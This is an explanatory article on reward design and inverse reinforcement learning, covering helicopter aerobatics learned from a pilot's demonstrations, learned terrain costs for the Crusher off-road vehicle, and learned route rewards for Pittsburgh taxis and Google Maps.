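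Recent papers still use hand-written rewards. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the lane centre. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses rewards and penalties of 2, 10 and 50, which its designers chose after "empirical fine-tuning". In *CORAL* (2026), a system for simulated city driving, the car earns 100 for reaching the goal, before scaling for the route and stage of training, and loses 60 for a crash and 10 for running out of time. On those terms alone, driving earns more on average than waiting for time to run out if the car completes more than about 31% of its routes and crashes on the rest, though the reward's many smaller terms would change that figure. Three papers can't show how common such rewards are, but *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for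 Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) still lists sparse rewards among the persistent problems in about 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator, so designers still have a reason to shape rewards.

Changing the reward's safety term has reduced crashes somewhat. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a new way of measuring risk cut the collision rate in simulated traffic from 42.5% to 35.5%, and the full version of the reward did better still. But a collision on about a third of trips is still far more than a drunk teenage driver would have.

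The preference check has developed furthest outside driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) replaces its pass-or-fail result with a score from −1 to 1 that measures how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. In the paper's driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% averages 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. These four options form six pairs. A person who would rather stay parked than take that risk, but agrees with the rest of the ranking, disagrees on one pair, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

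Eleven practitioners tried the score on Hungry Thirsty. With it, they chose rewards that led to good policies 41% more often, and most of them preferred having it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) later studied people adjusting the weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game much simpler than traffic. One of the paper's authors supplied the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips.

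Knox and colleagues note that seven of the eight checks apply equally well to a reward learned from people, because they test the finished function rather than how it was made. The exception is the check on trial and error, though a learned reward can also overfit. The risk calculation may be especially useful for rewards learned from demonstrations. Recordings of good drivers contain hardly any crashes, so they give little evidence of how bad a crash is compared with a late arrival. An engineer can at least compute the indifference point to find out what the learned reward assumes.

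## Helicopter aerobatics learned from a human pilot

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng published an algorithm that may let engineers avoid choosing the weights of a reward. It needs only a set of features, a model of how actions change the state, and recordings of an expert. It looks for behaviour as good as the expert's, an approach they called *apprenticeship learning*. Between 2006 and 2010 they and other Stanford researchers used a human pilot's flights to teach aerobatics to a model helicopter. The flights supplied the paths to follow and the data for a model of the helicopter's physics, but the researchers still set the weights by hand.

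### Matching the expert's feature totals

The algorithm works with *feature expectations*, which are the average totals of each feature over a run, with later steps discounted. Write μ for a policy's list of totals and μ_E for the expert's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's average return is simply w·μ. The algorithm then runs a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its totals.
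2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert's return beats that of every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The driver behind the lorry had an average delay of 1.20 and an average risk of 0.85. Suppose the first policy always stays behind, with delay 2 and risk 0. She accepts more risk than this policy to save time, so the first weights are −0.69 for delay and +0.73 for risk. The best policy under these weights is the tight overtake, with delay 0 and risk 3. The next weights, which have to put her ahead of both policies, are −0.83 for delay and −0.55 for risk, and they make the ordinary overtake best. No weights can then put her ahead of all three policies, because a mixture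 of 25% staying, 70% ordinary overtaking and 5% tight overtaking exactly matches her average delay and risk. Her margin over the policies found so far has fallen from 1.17 to 0.19 to zero, so the loop stops.

The first weights rewarded dangerous flying because they were chosen only to distinguish the pilot from one timid policy. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" in each round as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy found so far.

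The guarantee that a policy with the expert's totals also earns the expert's return has a short proof. Let w* be the expert's true weights, which nobody knows, and suppose that w* has length at most 1. If a policy's totals are within ε of the expert's, then

|w*·μ − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The left side is the difference between the two returns. The bound depends only on the length of w*, not its direction, so it holds for every reward that is linear in the features. If the true reward is only approximately linear, the policy's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest approximation error. Abbeel and Ng warn that the algorithm may never recover the true weights, another instance of reward ambiguity.

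The loop ends with a list of policies, at least one of which does as well as the expert to within ε. A person can inspect them and pick one, or the program can draw one at random at the start of each run, using the proportions that match the expert's totals. In the lorry example, drawing at random would produce a car that overtakes tightly on one trip in twenty.

Abbeel and Ng also worked out how many demonstrations are enough for the guarantee. With 15 features, a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible return, and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. They needed far fewer in a test on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with rewards hidden in a few of its 64 regions. The algorithm came close to the expert's return after a handful of demonstrations, while three simpler methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more or never came that close. The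 comparison favours the algorithm somewhat, since it started with a model of how each action moved it around the grid.

### Five driving styles

Their second test was a simulated three-lane highway. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and can steer into any lane or off the road on either side. Five features record its position across the road, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One researcher drove in each of five styles for two minutes. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection.

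| Style | Time in collision, person | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight of a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.23 |
| Keep to the right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.11 |
| Drive off the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.11 |
| Keep to the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.01 |

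The last two drivers spent the same share of time in collisions, but one was aiming at the cars and the other was indifferent to them. The weights reflect this difference. The indifferent driver's weight is close to zero for a collision and 0.81 for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng's theory did not guarantee such sensible weights.

The match was looser elsewhere. The person trying to hit cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the learned policy. The experiment also had no true reward to score the policies against, so the claim that the algorithm reproduced every style is based on these averages and on watching the car. The researchers had defined the styles by lanes and collisions, which the features measure, so a driver who cared about something else would have been a harder test.

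### What the helicopter's reward had to balance

The helicopter was a radio-controlled competition model about 1.35 metres long. Helicopters are unstable, and according to *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a 2009 commentary on the Stanford work, behavioural cloning had a poor record even with a small plane. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning in a learned model to teach a helicopter to hover and fly some competition manoeuvres.

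A reward for hovering needs more than a penalty for moving away from a point, because the main rotor pushes only along its own axis and the helicopter has to tilt to come back from a sideways drift. The reward therefore has to trade position against tilt, speed and movement of the controls. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2009) explain in *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control* that when this trade-off is wrong, some errors grow until the helicopter strays into conditions that its physics model describes badly, or the controller corrects other errors so hard that its commands become unsafe.

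In a flip, the helicopter turns nose over tail through 360 degrees, ideally staying in place. A quarter of the way round, its rotor points sideways and cannot hold it up, so it drops and has to regain the height by reversing its thrust while upside down. No controller can keep it at a fixed point throughout the flip, so there is always some error, and the reward weights determine which kind. In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways round a circle with its nose or tail towards the centre. Its speed v, radius r and tilt θ are related by tan θ = v²/(rg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5.3 metres per second on a 5-metre radius, the tilt is about 30 degrees.

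For these manoeuvres, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, used a quadratic reward, the negative of a weighted sum of squares:

reward = −(w₁ × position error² + w₂ × velocity error² + …).

The reward had 24 features, which covered errors in position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation; the size of the control inputs and their change from one step to the next; and running totals of past errors. When the reward is quadratic and the physics is approximately linear, a computer can find the best controller quickly.

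The researchers added some of these terms after watching controllers fail. The first controllers flicked the inputs between high and low values, so the researchers added a penalty for changing the inputs. They added the running totals because wind and errors in the model pushed the helicopter steadily off target. Without the running total for heading, the funnels had heading errors of 20 to 40 degrees and often failed completely. A running total for position did not help, and giving it a large weight often made the controllers unstable.

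### Weights tuned by hand

To find the 24 weights, the team recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm on it. The intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. In the lorry example, the first weights similarly favoured the tight overtake, which is harmless in a simulator but would do harm on a road.

So the researchers adjusted the reward weights by hand instead of using the algorithm. They looked for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot, and raised or lowered the weights on those features. For instance, if the helicopter held its position better than the pilot but used larger control inputs, they would increase the penalty on inputs and reduce the penalty on position error. This follows the same principle as the gradient in maximum entropy IRL, except that a person chose the direction and size of each step.

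For the flips, the researchers spent about an hour choosing reward weights by hand until a simulated helicopter could flip indefinitely. The real helicopter oscillated during its flips, which it had not done under the pilot's control, so the researchers raised the penalty for changing the control inputs, which produced the final controller. They used the same weights for rolls.

The researchers also used the pilot's flights to build a model of the helicopter's physics, because exploring by trying unfamiliar actions, as reinforcement learning usually does, would have crashed it. They designed a controller in simulation and tried it on the real machine. If it flew badly, they added the new data to the model and repeated the process, never needing more than three rounds.

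The resulting funnels were better than a human's. Over twelve circuits, the typical errors were 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. Expert pilots can stay that accurate for one or two circuits at most. The flips and rolls were reliable, but the researchers later rated them novice-level.

### Inferring the flight the pilot intended

No helicopter could fly the hand-written target path for the flips. For the *tic-toc*, in which the helicopter swings rapidly back and forth with its tail towards the ground, the researchers tried repeatedly to write a workable path and failed. A recorded flight avoids this problem because the helicopter has already flown it, but a controller that follows the recording also repeats the pilot's mistakes.

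In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) treated several recordings as imperfect attempts at the same intended flight, and inferred that flight from them. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the whole procedure. The researchers first fit a crude physics model to 20 minutes of varied flying, and use that model for every manoeuvre. The pilot then demonstrates the new manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers keep the best five or so.

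These recordings run at different speeds. If the helicopter is upside down after 0.8 seconds in one flip and after 1.0 seconds in another, averaging the recordings at each point in time blends different parts of the manoeuvre and may produce a physically impossible motion. The algorithm instead stretches and compresses each recording until corresponding moments line up, a technique called dynamic time warping that is also used in speech recognition.

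Two equations connect the recordings with the hidden intended path:

next intended state = crude model's prediction + slowly changing correction + noise

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + slow drift + noise

The first equation requires the path to be one that the helicopter can approximately fly. The drift in the second allows for a pilot who unintentionally wanders off the spot during a flip. The algorithm estimates the most probable intended path and the size of each kind of noise while holding the alignment fixed, then realigns the recordings while holding the path fixed. It repeats these two steps until the results converge.

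The researchers could also add the kind of advice an instructor gives a novice. They specified that flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place and that loops should lie in a vertical plane, and they set how strictly each rule applied. The inferred loops were rounder than the pilot's, even though the researchers hadn't specified that loops should be round.

This method depends on the pilot making different mistakes on different flights. It would treat a mistake he made every time as intended, unless the advice ruled it out. Later methods that learn from poor demonstrations ranked by quality try to overcome this limit.

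The next step is a better physics model. The crude one ignores the air that the helicopter stirs up, and in violent manoeuvres it misjudged vertical acceleration by as much as 3 g, three times the acceleration due to gravity. The researchers could not measure the airflow, but its effects are similar each time the helicopter reaches the same point in a manoeuvre. With the recordings aligned, they could fit a separate model for each moment t, giving data from another moment t′ the weight

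exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²),

with σ between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, data from a second away count 37% as much as data from the moment itself, and data from two seconds away only 2%.

Finally, a controller follows the intended path under a quadratic reward that penalises deviations from it. Twenty times a second, it replans the next two seconds from the helicopter's actual position, using penalties computed before take-off to account for everything after that. During one tic-toc, a gust pushed the helicopter so far off course that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back, which a controller computed entirely in advance could not have managed. The researchers also fed data from the automatic flights back into the physics model, which cut the typical position error in the first airshow from 3.29 to 1.75 metres.

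### Airshows and landings without power

With this method the helicopter flew continuous flips, rolls and tic-tocs. It also flew two complete airshows, performing loops, stall turns, fast backward funnels and inverted hovering one after another without a break. The tic-toc worked on the first attempt. In repeated rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, half as much as with the 2006 controller. Teaching it a new manoeuvre took less than an hour.

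The pilot, Garett Oku, agreed that the helicopter flew the manoeuvres better than he had in his demonstrations. Plots of its position support this, showing that it stayed closer to the intended path than he did and varied less between flights. But the algorithm had inferred that path, so the plots measure only how closely the controller followed it. The evidence that the path itself was good aerobatics is largely Oku's judgement.

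For landings without engine power, the researchers departed from the expert's approach. In an *autorotation*, the helicopter glides down while the air turns its rotor, then pitches back to slow itself just above the ground. Oku prefers to come in fast, because he can judge height accurately and time the final movement well. The automatic system had the same aim, but a slower approach was safer for it because it measured height less accurately than he did and rotor speed more accurately. The researchers therefore slowed down his best demonstration for the system to follow. All 25 test landings were gentle and caused no damage.

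### Chaos from demonstrations of flips

Pilots regard *chaos* as one of the hardest manoeuvres in helicopter aerobatics. The helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning about its vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees per second. The automatic version used demonstrations of ordinary flips and no recordings of chaos.

The standard controller could not handle the spin, so Abbeel and colleagues separated the spin from the rest of the motion. They removed rotation about the vertical axis from the flip path and the direction of the tail from the reward. The new controller steered only the plane in which the rotor turns, whichever way the tail pointed. They then set the spin by hand to 320 degrees per second. At that rate the helicopter turns 16 degrees between one command and the next, so they rotated each command by half that angle to compensate. Stanford's project page dates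 the first chaos video to November 2007.

The reward for the rotor's angle therefore carried over from flips to chaos, but only after people decided which part of the flip mattered, rewrote the reward and redesigned the controller.

### How much of the success belongs to IRL

Researchers differed on whether to call the method IRL. Coates and colleagues wrote in 2008 that it resembles IRL, but that IRL extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory". *The Ultimate Pilot Program* calls it IRL because the reward specifies which trajectories are desirable and how to penalise deviations from them. On that view, the pilot's flights supplied the target trajectory, and people supplied most of the weights for penalising deviations from it.

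The target path turned out to matter more than the weights. Suppose a target path is impossible to fly, so that the errors in position and tilt must add up to at least 1 in some invented unit. With equal weights on the squared errors, the best controller has an error of 0.5 in each. If position has nine times the weight of tilt, the errors are 0.1 in position and 0.9 in tilt. If the path is possible to fly, both errors can be zero and the weights hardly matter. The helicopter results were close to this last case. Coates, Abbeel and Ng reported in *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control* that a wide range of weights worked with the learned paths, and that scaling the features to roughly equal size was often enough.

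So the 2004 algorithm contributed mainly a rule for tuning by hand, and a better target later made the tuning less important. It is harder to tell how much the learned paths and the improved physics each contributed. Both had changed since the 2006 flips and rolls, and the controller had also begun replanning during flight. The failed tic-tocs suggest that the path mattered, but they also used the older controller.

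People still designed much of the system. They chose the features, the weights, the form of the physics model, the best demonstrations and the advice about each manoeuvre, although the news report *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008) credited the machines with learning by watching.

A reward for following a path is also useful in fewer situations than the rewards from the highway test. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng discussed an earlier robot arm whose reward penalised deviations from a demonstrated movement, and wrote that the same approach would fail on a highway because the traffic is different every time. A fixed path describes a loop well because an empty sky is much the same every time. For longer missions, Abbeel and colleagues proposed learning a library of short manoeuvres and having a planner join them together. Tang, Singh and colleagues (2010), in *Parameterized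 maneuver learning for autonomous helicopter flight*, went further and learned adjustable versions of manoeuvres from several demonstrations.

The weights matter again when the surroundings vary. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) inferred the weights on a robotic car's different costs from a few demonstrated drives and used them to plan its routes through a parking lot.

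## Path costs for off-road robots and Google Maps

A path planner is a program that finds the route across a map with the lowest total cost. Standard planners such as Dijkstra's algorithm and A* do this exactly and quickly if every stretch of ground has a positive cost. Setting the costs is harder, because somebody has to decide how many metres of dense bushes an off-road robot should cross to avoid a small ditch, or how many extra minutes a driver should spend to avoid a U-turn. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) developed a method that learns the costs from routes that people choose.

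### Maximum margin planning

The method needs a map with measured features for each stretch of ground, and a path that a person chose between two points. It repeats three steps:

1. Plan the cheapest path under the current costs.
2. Compare the feature totals of the planned path with those of the person's path.
3. Raise the weight of whatever the planned path has more of, and lower the weight of whatever the person's path has more of.

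Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person drives 150 metres over grass to get round a thicket. The straight route is only 100 metres long, but 60 of those metres are through bushes. The person's path has 110 more metres of grass and 60 fewer of bushes. If each metre of difference changes a weight by 0.002, the costs develop like this:

| | Grass, per metre | Bushes, per metre | Person's path | Straight path |
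| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 150 | 100 |
| After one update | 0.78 | 1.12 | 117 | 98.4 |
| After two updates | 0.56 | 1.24 | 84 | 96.8 |

After two updates, the planner also goes round the bushes. The person's path shows only that bushes cost at least 1.83 times as much as grass. If the same person elsewhere crosses 90 metres of grass and 10 metres of bushes instead of taking a 160-metre detour over grass, bushes cost at most 7 times as much. Each further path narrows the range a little.

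To rule out the trivial answer of zero costs everywhere, Ratliff and colleagues require the person's path to cost less than each alternative by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from the person's path. They enforce this during training by giving the planner a discount on every stretch that is off the person's path. With a discount of 0.1 per metre, the straight path in the last row costs 86.8, still more than the 84 for the person's path, so the margin is met. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell compare the discount to giving students difficult problems so that they find the simple ones easier.

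The quantity that the method minimises is

(cost of the person's path − cost of the cheapest path after discounts) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The bracket can't be negative, because the person's path is one of the candidates and gets no discount. It is zero when the person's path has a lower cost than every alternative by at least the required margin. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the method could satisfy any margin by multiplying all the costs by a large enough number. If no weights satisfy the margin for every demonstration, the method allows some violations but keeps them small.

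The update has the same form as the gradient in maximum entropy IRL, but it uses the feature totals of one lowest-cost path instead of an average over all paths. It therefore needs only a planner, which can be any existing program. If a person's path costs less than the lowest-cost discounted alternative, it also costs less than all the others, so the method never has to list them.

A weighted sum of features can't represent some costs. Tall grass may be harmless and a low, solid object passable, but an object both tall and solid would wreck the vehicle. The successor method, LEARCH (for "learning to search"), allows costs of almost any form. It marks each place on the planned path +1 and each place on the person's path −1, then fits an ordinary regression to predict the marks from the features. It then multiplies the cost of every place by exp(η × prediction), where η is a small step size.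 Multiplying keeps the costs positive, as planners require. The costs of places on neither path also change if their features resemble those of marked places.

The costs depend on the demonstrator. According to *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*, a page on Ratliff's robot work, demonstrations of "stealthy" driving taught the planner to look for paths under dense vegetation, which most drivers would avoid.

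### The Crusher vehicle

Crusher was a large unmanned off-road vehicle designed at Carnegie Mellon University and funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. It could cross ditches, boulders and thick vegetation. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes its task as getting safely from one point to another in the least possible time, through a series of waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart.

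Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) explain in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* why simpler schemes did not suit the Crusher robot. Dividing the ground into passable and impassable makes a robot either too bold or too timid, because most wild terrain is somewhere in between. Scoring terrain by the probability of getting through accounts only for safety, but a good driver sometimes takes a small risk to avoid a long detour. Crusher also needed two cost functions, one for satellite and aerial data that covered the whole area in advance and another for its own cameras and laser scanners. The team called tuning both by hand "a large source of frustration".

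Experts drew paths on a map as examples for the overhead data, and operators drove Crusher by remote control for a total of about 3 kilometres as examples for the onboard sensors. The researchers had to adapt LEARCH for the onboard sensors because a robot can see only a short distance ahead and keeps changing its plan. They treated each moment of a drive as a separate example, and compared the route the operator went on to drive with the route Crusher would have planned from what its sensors had detected by then.

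The operators made mistakes, and some of their paths would not be optimal under any terrain costs. Suppose someone takes a 110-metre path across a uniform field of grass when a 100-metre path would do. The planner always chooses the shorter path, so every update pushes the cost of grass towards zero, which spoils what the algorithm has learned about grass from other demonstrations. Silver and colleagues fixed this by giving the upward and downward marks equal total weight, so that they cancel on a uniform field. They also let the algorithm replace each demonstrated path with the lowest-cost path inside a narrow corridor around it. In one example, where the person had driven slightly too close to some trees, this tripled the learned cost of trees.

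An operator may also drive into a dead end that nobody could see from outside, and the recording then makes driving in and out again look like the preferred route. Silver and colleagues fitted a very flexible cost function to each drive separately and discarded the moments that even this function could not explain. In a test on one drive, discarding about 10% of the moments slightly improved predictions for other drives. The filter can also discard sensible behaviour whose cause the sensors missed, so the researchers suggest that an engineer review what it removes.

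### Learned and hand-tuned costs on Crusher

To make an overhead cost map by hand, engineers trained a classifier to sort the imagery into terrain types and then chose a cost for each type. Silver and colleagues compared this method with LEARCH on a site of 2 square kilometres. The manual map took an hour of expert time, while drawing example paths for LEARCH took 12 minutes. They also measured how far the planned paths strayed from a separate set of expert paths, on a scale from 0 to 1. The hand-tuned map scored 0.56 and the learned map 0.43. LEARCH scored 0.52 when given only the classifier's five outputs, so better costs for the terrain types account for less than a third of the improvement. The rest came from details in the imagery that the classifier had discarded.

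In two field experiments Crusher drove the same course twice, and only the overhead map changed between runs.

| | Distance | Average speed | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course 1, learned map | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| Course 1, hand-tuned map | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Course 2, learned map | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s | 17,942 | 100.2 |
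| Course 2, hand-tuned map | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s | 21,220 | 517.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly further but faster, and crossed easier ground. The costs in the table come from the onboard sensors, which at the time still used a hand-tuned cost function. The result is more convincing because the method under test did not produce the scores. The comparison covered only two courses, but the differences in average cost were statistically significant when the researchers counted each leg between waypoints as a trial. Crusher later drove more than 600 kilometres on learned maps in trials that the project's sponsor monitored.

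The onboard cost function was a stronger baseline. Engineers had worked on it for more than three years, making 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters, according to their version-control logs. Silver and colleagues estimated that this work took at least hundreds of hours, while collecting the demonstrations took only a few. They compared it with three learned versions over about 150 kilometres, divided into 295 legs for each version.

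| Onboard cost function | Commanded speed | Turning rate | Changes of direction, per metre | Safety stops, per leg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 m/s | 6.56°/s | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 m/s | 4.96°/s | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 m/s | 5.93°/s | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Local planner, adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 m/s | 5.08°/s | 0.082 | 0.030 |

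The version in the last row drove faster than the hand-tuned one, turned and backed up less, and drew less motor current. The stops work out to 9 against 8, too few for the trial to have detected a moderate difference in safety. On this evidence, learning gave similar safety and somewhat smoother driving for far less work.

The version trained with the long-range planner needed 16 stops, twice as many as the hand-tuned one. Crusher used a long-range planner that ignored how the vehicle can turn, and a local planner that chose from a limited set of feasible manoeuvres. Costs just high enough to steer the long-range planner round an obstacle were too low to make the local planner swerve. The researchers therefore trained with the local planner, and got the best results when they first replaced each demonstrated path with the most similar manoeuvre in that planner's set.

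So the learned costs were those that made one particular planner behave like the operators, not simply a record of what the operators preferred. Another planner with the same costs drove more dangerously. Engineers still designed the planners, the terrain features and the measure of difference between paths. But if they improved the sensors' software, they could learn new costs by running the old recordings through it, without any more driving. The Crusher costs covered only the ground, not the vehicle's motions. In his thesis *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains*, Silver (2010) extended the approach to driving styles and preferences among manoeuvres.

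### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Road networks are easy to describe, but drivers disagree more about the best route. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places in Pittsburgh. No route got more than eight votes, and 15 students changed their choice depending on the time of day or the weather. Four commercial map services recommended three different routes for the same trip. The researchers also cite a study of 2,517 real trips, in which drivers took the fastest route, as calculated by planning software, only 35% of the time.

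Researchers collected location data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments. The features were each segment's road type, speed and number of lanes, and the turns between segments. The researchers used maximum entropy IRL to learn one set of weights for these features from about 1,850 trips. They then tested the model on 7,403 other trips by using it to find the most probable route between each trip's start and destination.

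| Model | Share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning does badly here because, as Ziebart and colleagues had predicted, no set of costs can make every driver's route clearly the best when drivers disagree. The hand-written reward was a weak baseline because it accounted only for speed.

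### A reward for every road in the world

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues applied the same idea to Google Maps in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023, revised 2024). Their graph has about 200 million states, each a road segment, and the actions are the permitted turns between segments. The features include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. The demonstrations are anonymised trips from two weeks of navigation. The average car trip is 9.7 kilometres long and crosses about 100 segments.

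A graph of this size doesn't fit in a processor's fast memory, so the researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. A region has to be at least as large as a metropolitan area, because training must consider every reasonable route between a trip's start and end. The split also lets the rewards reflect local habits, and models did worse outside their own region. Within each region, the researchers merged segments that have only one way out and rearranged junctions with unusually many exits. These changes made training 2.7 times faster and barely affected the routes.

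The planning inside every training step still takes a lot of computation. Maximum margin planning needs only the lowest-cost path, which is quick to find, but it works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. Maximum entropy IRL works well with such drivers but has to account for all possible paths. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which models a driver who chooses probabilistically among turns for the next H steps and then follows the best path.

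RHIP first computes the reward of the best path to the destination from every segment, and takes this as the segment's initial value. It then updates the values H times with the rule

value of a segment = log Σ exp(reward of a turn + value of the next segment),

where the sum runs over the available turns. Each update takes account of alternative routes one step further ahead. The probability of a turn is proportional to the exponential inside the sum. As in the earlier methods, the algorithm then compares the segments that the real driver used with those that the model expects, and adjusts the rewards.

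Suppose, with invented numbers, that a left turn leads to one route with a cost of 10, and a right turn leads to a junction where two routes begin, each with a total cost of 10.5. The horizon determines how likely the left turn is:

| Horizon H | Equivalent older method | Probability of turning left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Maximum margin planning (apart from the margin) | 100% |
| 1 | Bayesian IRL | 62% |
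| ∞ | Maximum entropy IRL | 45% |

With H = 0, the model always takes the lowest-cost route. With H = 1, it compares only the best route after each turn, so the second route on the right makes no difference. With an unlimited horizon, every route counts, and the two on the right are together more probable than the one on the left. In tests, H = 10 gave slightly more accurate routes than maximum entropy IRL and trained 70% faster. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people plan this way too, carefully for the next few turns and roughly after that, but a small gain in accuracy is weak evidence of how drivers plan.

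A finite horizon also prevents a sum in maximum entropy IRL from becoming infinite. Without one, the method has to add up the probability weights of infinitely many paths to any destination, because road maps contain loops. If every junction had three exits, each with a cost of 1, each extra step would triple the number of paths and divide the weight of each by 2.72. The total weight would grow by about 10% with each step, so the sum over all path lengths would be infinite. With a cost of 1.2, the total weight would shrink by about 10% with each step and the sum would be finite. Training can therefore break down when the costs get too close to zero, and Barnes and colleagues had to choose starting values and step sizes carefully to prevent it.

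### Learned rewards against hand-tuned penalties

The hand-written baseline reward was predicted travel time plus penalties that engineers had tuned for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. A route counted as correct only if every segment matched the driver's route. The researchers compared many methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Syracuse and Kolkata, and then trained the best one for driving routes worldwide.

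| Reward | Cars, nine areas | Two-wheelers, nine areas | Cars, worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| Maximum margin planning, best version | 48.5% | 52.3% | – |
| Maximum entropy IRL, best version | 50.1% | 54.9% | – |
| RHIP, best version | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

Worldwide, the learned reward exactly matched about 16% more car trips than the hand-tuned one. The improvement for scooters and other two-wheelers was about 24%, but this was measured only in the nine areas. Google's announcement of the work, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), presents both figures as global. The hand-tuned penalties made two-wheeler routes slightly worse than using travel time alone. Exact matching is a strict test because a trip fails if even one side street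 differs. Measured by the overlap between the predicted route and the one taken, the worldwide improvement is smaller, from 69% to 72%.

RHIP beat the next-best algorithm by about 0.2 percentage points, but the form of the reward made a much larger difference. RHIP matched 45.5% of car trips in the nine areas with a simple weighted sum of road features, and 46.3% with a neural network. Adding a separate adjustable number for every road segment raised the match rate to 50.3%. These per-segment numbers account for more than half of the total gain over the hand-tuned reward.

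Many of these numbers seem to correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, and the app sent people on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed and drivers kept going through, so training gave the segment a large bonus that cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, training gave a large penalty to a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable. These corrections help users, but they apply to particular places and don't measure how much drivers in general dislike gates. They also can't help on a new road that nobody has driven.

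Barnes and colleagues started training from the hand-written reward, so they compared the engineers' penalties alone with the same penalties corrected using data from millions of trips.

### Why Google learned a reward and not a policy

A navigation policy would have to specify which way to turn on every segment for every possible destination. With 200 million segments, that makes 40 quadrillion combinations. A reward needs only one number for each permitted turn, because a driver dislikes a rough road equally whatever the destination. The planner accounts for the destination.

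A neural network could represent a policy more compactly than a table, but Google would have to run it for every step of every requested route, about 100 times for an average trip. With a reward, the company computes the rewards for the whole map once, stores them and answers each request with a fast graph search. A reward is also easier to update. Ziebart and colleagues noted that when a road in their taxi model becomes congested, only that road's cost has to rise for the model's traffic to move to other routes. With a policy, the best turn could change on every segment from which drivers used to reach that road.

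### What a matched route measures

The match rate measures how well the system predicts drivers, and drivers do not always take the best route. They may follow a habit, miss a turn or not know about a shortcut. Barnes and colleagues removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, but acknowledge that their reward will still include some patterns that don't reflect what people want. They do not report how the system affects travel time, accidents or satisfaction. When announcing the work, Barnes mentioned benefits to users in live experiments but gave no figures.

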